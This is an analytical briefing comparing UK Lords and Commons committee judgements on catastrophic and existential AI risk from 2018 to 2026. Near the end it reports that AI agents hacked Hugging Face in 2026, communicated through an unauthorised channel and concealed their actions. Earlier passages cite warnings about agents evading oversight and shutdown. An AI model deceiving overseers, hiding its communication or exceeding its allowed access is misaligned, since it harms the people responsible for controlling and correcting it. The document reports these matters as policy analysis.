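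The committee judged it "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years and "highly likely" that they would not within ten. It called the overall likelihood "non-zero" and a "remote chance", and gave no percentages. It said the government should keep monitoring the possibility but not let it distract from AI's opportunities or from more limited, immediate risks.

The report's summary is more dismissive, calling concerns about existential risk "exaggerated". That is a fair response to anyone who expected extinction within a few years, but it does not follow for people who thought extinction possible in the longer term and wanted governments to prepare. To show that they were exaggerating, the committee would have needed to explain why their estimates were too high. Instead it described the threat as "highly disputed" and found no consensus on how likely it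 was.

Stowell spoke of "far-off and improbable risks" in a statement quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon in its article *Large language models and generative AI House of Lords report*. UK Parliament called a "robot apocalypse" "not likely" in *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future*, its popular version of the Lords report.

### The government's reply on warning signs

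The science secretary, Donelan (2024), replied on 17 April, answering 14 of the committee's findings and recommendations on risk together. She wrote that the government took catastrophic risks very seriously. A central team was running an AI risk register that covered catastrophic and immediate risks, and AISI would evaluate models for misuse, loss of control and harm to society. She defined catastrophic risks as those that could have "widespread and extreme impacts", without the figures the peers had used.

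Donelan did not commit AISI to publishing warning indicators or an assessment of the pathways to catastrophe. The model evaluations she described are useful for finding out what a particular model can do, but they do not establish in advance which results should make the government act, as warning indicators would.

Parliament published the UK Government's reply, *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024), on 2 May. In a letter dated the same day, Stowell (2024) welcomed the work on safety tests for high-risk models and pressed the minister on copyright, competition and the influence of technology companies. She did not mention warning indicators, which the committee had called an "immediate priority". Donelan (2024) did not mention them either when she replied on 16 May, three and a half months after the committee's report, although she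 added that AISI would consider open-source systems too.

Peers debated the report on 21 November 2024, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). Lord Strasburger praised it but said he was "deeply worried" by the "breakneck pace" of development with almost no regulation.

### The Commons in 2024: low probability, but not to be ignored

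The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took a firmer view in its final report than it had nine months earlier. It wrote that existential risk "may not be an immediate concern but it should not be ignored", and that regulators should focus on the "here and now". It said the government's phrase, "high impact but low probability", appeared accurate.

The MPs relied mostly on papers the government had published. One was a discussion paper for the Bletchley Park summit, which said that people might lose control of AI either by handing it more and more decisions or because AI systems actively sought influence. Another was the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published 11 days before the MPs' own report. It warned that AI agents might in some cases gather resources, interfere with oversight and avoid being switched off, because doing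 so would help them reach their goals. The MPs also noted that AISI planned to examine whether systems could copy themselves, deceive people and create more powerful AI. In 2023, by contrast, the MPs had stated that AI does not improve itself or make independent decisions.

The international report found no consensus among experts on how likely the worst outcomes were or when they might happen. The MPs quoted this finding but accepted the government's assessment of "low probability" without explaining why. Like the peers, they stated their conclusion more confidently than the evidence they set out could support.

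The MPs mainly proposed that regulators deal with present harms while the national security agencies, supported by AISI, assess and respond to existential risk. If the danger grew more acute, they said, governments should discuss it at international meetings such as the AI safety summits. They did not say how anyone would recognise that the danger had grown. They cited the Lords report elsewhere, but in this passage they did not take up its request for warning indicators.

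### Open-weight models: proliferation or competition?

The committees also disagreed about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee saw these partly as a security problem. Google DeepMind told the committee that once a model is openly available, users can get around any safeguards and nobody can reverse its spread. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the forum 4chan, users reportedly took less than two weeks to turn it into chatbots that produced hate speech. The Royal Academy of Engineering pointed out that many models would be hosted overseas, where British regulators would struggle to oversee them.

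The peers still opposed a ban, which they thought would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. They recognised that open models help competition and let outside developers fix security flaws, and that spies, hackers or disgruntled employees could leak a closed model. They asked AISI to find ways of tracking models after release, and to review how far developers could safely publish the code, parameters and training data of some types of model.

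In 2023 the MPs set out both sides of the argument, including a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, that it would one day be "quite easy" to cause great harm with such models. By May 2024 they saw the main question as whether the market was diverse and competitive enough. In support, they quoted the Lords report's remark that British businesses would benefit from a mix of open and closed models, but did not quote its section on "uncontrollable proliferation".

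The MPs did consider misuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, had told them that offenders were making such images mostly with open-source tools. In response, they asked how the government would ensure that police and regulators had the resources to deal with harmful and illegal content. Those resources would not help anyone recall a dangerous model, although they would help the police pursue offenders.

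### The judgements side by side

The table gives the Lords Communications Committee two rows because it judged catastrophic and existential risk separately.

| Report | Definition | Time horizon | Probability | Action asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lords AI Committee, April 2018 | Superintelligence: machines far beyond human cognitive abilities | None | None given | No specific action on superintelligence; measures on misuse and legal liability |
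| Commons committee, August 2023 | A "major threat to human life" | None | None of its own | Address all twelve challenges, with protections for national security |
| Lords Communications Committee, February 2024: catastrophic risk | More than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or tens of billions of pounds in losses | Three years | Not likely, but not ruled out | Publish pathways and warning indicators; make safety tests mandatory for the riskiest models |
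| Lords Communications Committee, February 2024: existential risk | A global threat to human life | Three and ten years | Almost certainly not within three years; highly likely not within ten | Monitor it, without neglecting opportunities and nearer risks |
| Commons committee, May 2024 | No definition of its own; cites loss of control | None, but "not an immediate concern" in substance | Low | Leave it mainly to national security agencies and AISI; hold international talks if the risk grows |

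## Why did the risk judgements differ, and how have they held up?

The 2018 report differs from the later ones mostly because the Lords AI Committee was judging technology that could do far less. The two 2024 reports came to similar conclusions and differed mainly in tone, which timing does little to explain. The Lords' three-year forecast has two months left to run and has not failed so far, but advances in AI have made some of the reasoning behind it out of date.

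### Before and after large language models

When peers debated the 2018 report that November, several committee members explained how they had thought about advanced AI (House of Lords, 2018). The Bishop of Oxford said that killer robots and artificial general intelligence had kept him awake when he first took up the subject. He came to think those risks were "probably more than a generation away" and worried instead about the AI already changing politics and work. Lord Giddens saw "good logical reasons" why machines would never match human intelligence. Lord Clement-Jones, the chair, said the committee had accepted neither the "lurid forecasts of doom and destruction" nor the blind optimism that surrounded its work.

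The Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 fell between the MPs' interim report and the Lords' report on LLMs. Before the summit, the government published a discussion paper on frontier AI risks, and both committees relied on it in 2024. This probably helps explain why their risk judgements ended up so close.

### Remit and method

Although its remit is the media and creative industries, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee analysed catastrophic risk much more fully than the Commons science and technology committee did. That remit may explain its interest in competition, but neither committee linked its remit to its judgement of risk, so any connection is inference.

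The documents better support the explanation that the committees used different methods. The peers borrowed the government's risk scale as "a helpful yardstick", and their three-year window came from the scope of their inquiry. Both choices affected the answer, because even a worried expert might say that AI is unlikely to kill more than 1,000 people within three years. The MPs set no threshold or date, so they could call the probability low without making a forecast that anyone could check.

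The committee's adviser, Michael Wooldridge, may also have influenced its judgement of risk. Lord Griffiths of Burry Port, a committee member, recalled in a Lords debate that Wooldridge had urged members at the outset to focus on the positive (Hansard, 21 November 2024). Griffiths had disagreed because some of the developments worried him. His account shows that the members did not all start with the same view, but not that Wooldridge's advice softened the report.

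### The case against "high-stakes AI safety"

The peers believed the government had moved too far towards "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety", and set out a timeline to show it. In spring 2023 ministers announced a £100 million taskforce to build up the UK's own abilities in foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include LLMs. By September they had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to reflect its role in evaluating risk.

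Over the same summer the government disbanded two advisory bodies with broader concerns: the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and the AI Council, which had promoted the growth and use of AI. In November the taskforce became AISI, with a budget of about £400 million to the end of the decade. The science department kept the taskforce's earlier work on public services and national capabilities.

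Witnesses disagreed about what this meant:

- Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton who had co-led the government's 2017 review of AI, said ministers had "pivoted" into "the tunnel of safety and security risks".
- Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, thought the national security problem was urgent and had to come before the opportunities.
- Dame Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, said the work was still balanced even though the rhetoric had changed. The committee found some programmes that supported her, including a £400,000 competition to make AI fairer.
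- Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, conceded that the government's "tone" had veered between innovation and risk. He said it had closed the advisory bodies to become more agile.

The committee sided with Hall, mainly because of an argument about expertise. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai told members that people often learn the skills needed for AI safety by working on commercial models. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that a country without a strong AI industry would lose influence over international standards. If they were right, neglecting industry would eventually weaken safety work too.

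This argument was about priorities and does not imply that the risks were small. The peers asked AISI to do more on catastrophic risk and wanted its advisers to include ethicists and social scientists.

Later events only partly support the argument. By November 2024 AISI had access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in some cases before release. The first two companies are American, so the UK had gained a role in testing foreign companies' models. But that role depended on the companies' agreement, which they could withdraw.

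### Regulatory capture

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee also worried about regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules in their own favour. Large developers might, for example, persuade officials that advanced models are so dangerous that every developer needs expensive safeguards, which start-ups and developers of open models might not be able to afford. Capture can also happen without deliberate lobbying, because officials who lack technical knowledge may rely on a few companies for advice and absorb their assumptions.

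Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, warned the peers about a "government-protected cartel" built on "speculative claims of AI risk". The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, feared that dominant companies would distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks". Baroness Stowell used almost the same phrase in her statement on the report. The similarity suggests that concern about regulatory capture influenced the committee's view of existential risk, though no member said so.

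A company's motive for stressing a danger doesn't show whether the danger is real, and Andreessen Horowitz, as an investor in AI, had its own reasons to play the risks down. The theory that AI companies exaggerated the danger to win favourable rules also fits poorly with the committee's evidence, because the committee cited Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among its sources for thinking a catastrophe unlikely within three years.

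The peers made recommendations that would be useful whoever is right about the risks. They wanted officials to measure how new rules affect competition, invite outsiders to challenge policy and consult on technical standards. They also wanted more openness about the financial interests of experts who join the government. Hogarth had invested in AI businesses before his appointment, and the department had arranged for him to sell holdings that might cause a conflict of interest. The committee said there was no suggestion that his investments had influenced his appointment or government policy. It recommended that people in such posts confirm publicly, within six months, that they have dealt with any conflicts.

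### Two similar judgements in 2024

The peers' dismissive language makes the two committees sound further apart than they were. Both thought the worst outcomes unlikely, wanted the government to keep watching for them, and put present harms first. The government could have followed both the MPs' main advice, not to ignore existential risk, and the peers', not to let it become a distraction.

The peers and MPs differed more on what to do about the risks than on how serious the risks were. The peers called existential fears "exaggerated" but still wanted tests to be compulsory and warning signs to be published. The MPs mostly left the matter to the security agencies and AISI, although they sounded more open to those fears.

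### What other peers made of the reports

Lord Rees of Ludlow, the Astronomer Royal, praised the 2018 report as "timely and balanced" in the House of Lords debate, but he was less confident than some of the committee's members about predicting the far future. He said few people in 1998 had foreseen what smartphones would do, and he thought it "rash" to forecast how far AI might change life over the following two decades. He noted that DeepMind's Go-playing program had reached one goal several years before its creators expected. He also cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought the bolder projections would remain science fiction for a long time.

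Other peers raised more specific problems. Lord Reid of Cardowan warned that a machine-learning system may achieve its goal by a method its designers never intended, and wanted an identifiable human to be responsible for every system. The committee had said that autonomous weapons deserved a full inquiry, and Lord Browne of Ladyton called for one.

Lord Henley, replying for the government, took up Rees's point and said the country should prepare for a range of possibilities over the next 20 or 30 years. He offered only continued discussion on weapons, within government and abroad. The Lords did not set up an inquiry into AI weapons until 2023.

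Six years later, Lord Strasburger was much more critical. According to Hansard, he complained that the Lords Communications Committee had given existential risk seven paragraphs out of 259. Misuse worried him, but he was more afraid that people would lose control of systems cleverer than themselves. The committee had written that it hoped concern about existential risk would decline, and he was "not happy to rely on hope". He borrowed Rees's argument that people insure their houses against fire although a fire is unlikely, and that an irreversible disaster justifies a larger premium. He asked what the government was doing about this risk.

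Stowell argued the opposite when she opened the debate. She told peers that "the greatest danger lies in failing to seize the opportunities" and that a country that concentrated on managing risks would fall behind. She wanted any compulsory tests to cover only the largest and riskiest models. But she also renewed the committee's call for better warning indicators, which she thought mattered more now that AI would "increasingly be able to direct itself".

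Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister, answered Strasburger by describing how experts disagreed. Yann LeCun of Meta had called fears for humanity "preposterously ridiculous", Geoffrey Hinton thought it was time to confront the danger, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a middle way. Vallance said a central government team was monitoring AI risks and would have to consider in the long term whether "autonomous harm" might emerge. He did not name any measure to prevent a loss of control, although Strasburger had asked for one.

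His answer on testing was also hard to follow. He promised binding requirements for the few companies building the most advanced models, but said the voluntary approach was right for safety tests.

### Has the three-year forecast held?

The Lords' forecast of no catastrophe runs until February 2027. The peers counted an event as catastrophic if it killed more than 1,000 people or caused more than £10 billion in financial damage, and no publicly known AI-related event has reached either threshold. For comparison, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee put the cost of the 2017 WannaCry cyber attack, which hit 30% of NHS trusts, at £92 million, less than 1% of the financial threshold.

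This result is weak evidence of how good the forecast was. The committee said only that a catastrophe was "not likely". Even if the true chance had been one in five, the three years would most probably have passed without a catastrophe. The ten-year forecast on existential risk does not end until 2034.

### Have the reasons held?

Stuart Russell had told the peers that LLMs could not yet carry out long-term plans. The committee should have found this less reassuring, because its own chapter on trends listed difficulty with multi-step tasks as a weakness of LLMs but described improvements within three years as "highly likely".

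AI models have since improved. METR, an American non-profit that tests them, rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 it reported that the length of task the best models could complete had been doubling about every seven months for six years. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI found a similar trend in cyber security, with the length doubling about every eight months.

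Chi Onwurah, the chair of the House of Commons committee, wrote in her letter that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had communicated through an unauthorised message board. Rough added in her briefing for the Commons Library that the agents took steps to conceal what they had done, and that the hack was one of several such incidents that summer.

The agents had linked many steps together to reach a goal. This is still far from carrying out a plan for months while people try to stop it, which is closer to what Russell had in mind. But the peers could no longer be reassured that AI was generally unable to plan.

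The premise that AI makes existing crimes easier remains a fair description of much of the misuse. In October 2026, Rough still described AI as making cybercrime quicker and easier to carry out at scale.

It does not describe the summer's incidents, in which AI agents took consequential actions their operators had not intended. The peers had listed loss of control among the general ways models might cause harm, but their four immediate security risks were all things people might do with AI. Reid's 2018 warning about systems that reach a goal by unintended means fits these incidents better.

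The prospect of a biological attack has also become harder to dismiss. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 noted that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025. The developers' tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

The premise that there were no warning indicators has held up best. There are more measurements than in 2024. AISI tests models before release, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. But each company sets its own level, and there is still no public agreement on which test result should make the government act. In November 2026, Liam Byrne's committee put the lack of agreed definitions of acceptable harm first among the ten gaps it identified.

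### How parliamentarians have responded

On 4 September 2026 Onwurah wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask what the Hugging Face incident meant for the UK's approach to AI safety and whether companies had to report such events. She also asked how confident the government was that developers tested their models properly before release. In 2024 her Commons committee, then chaired by Greg Clark, had told the next government to be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments failed, and she was now asking whether they had.

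In the letter, Onwurah also returned to the Lords' concern about capture. Matt Clifford, the former government adviser whose warning the MPs had quoted in 2023, had taken what she called a global lobbying role at Anthropic. He intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds research, much of it involving AI. She saw "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement.

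A week later more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to ban the building of superintelligence in the UK, in a letter published by the campaign group ControlAI. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party.

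The signatories wanted Burnham to support the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced on 8 September. The bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating a superintelligent system. They also asked him to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. They were a small minority of Parliament, but they wanted to legislate against a danger that the Lords committee had wanted the government only to monitor.

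The government said the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech proposing a new law, and such bills rarely pass without ministers' support. The government responded to the summer's incidents more narrowly, by planning a team to handle incidents caused by AI agents, according to Rough. It also had new powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them by mid-October.
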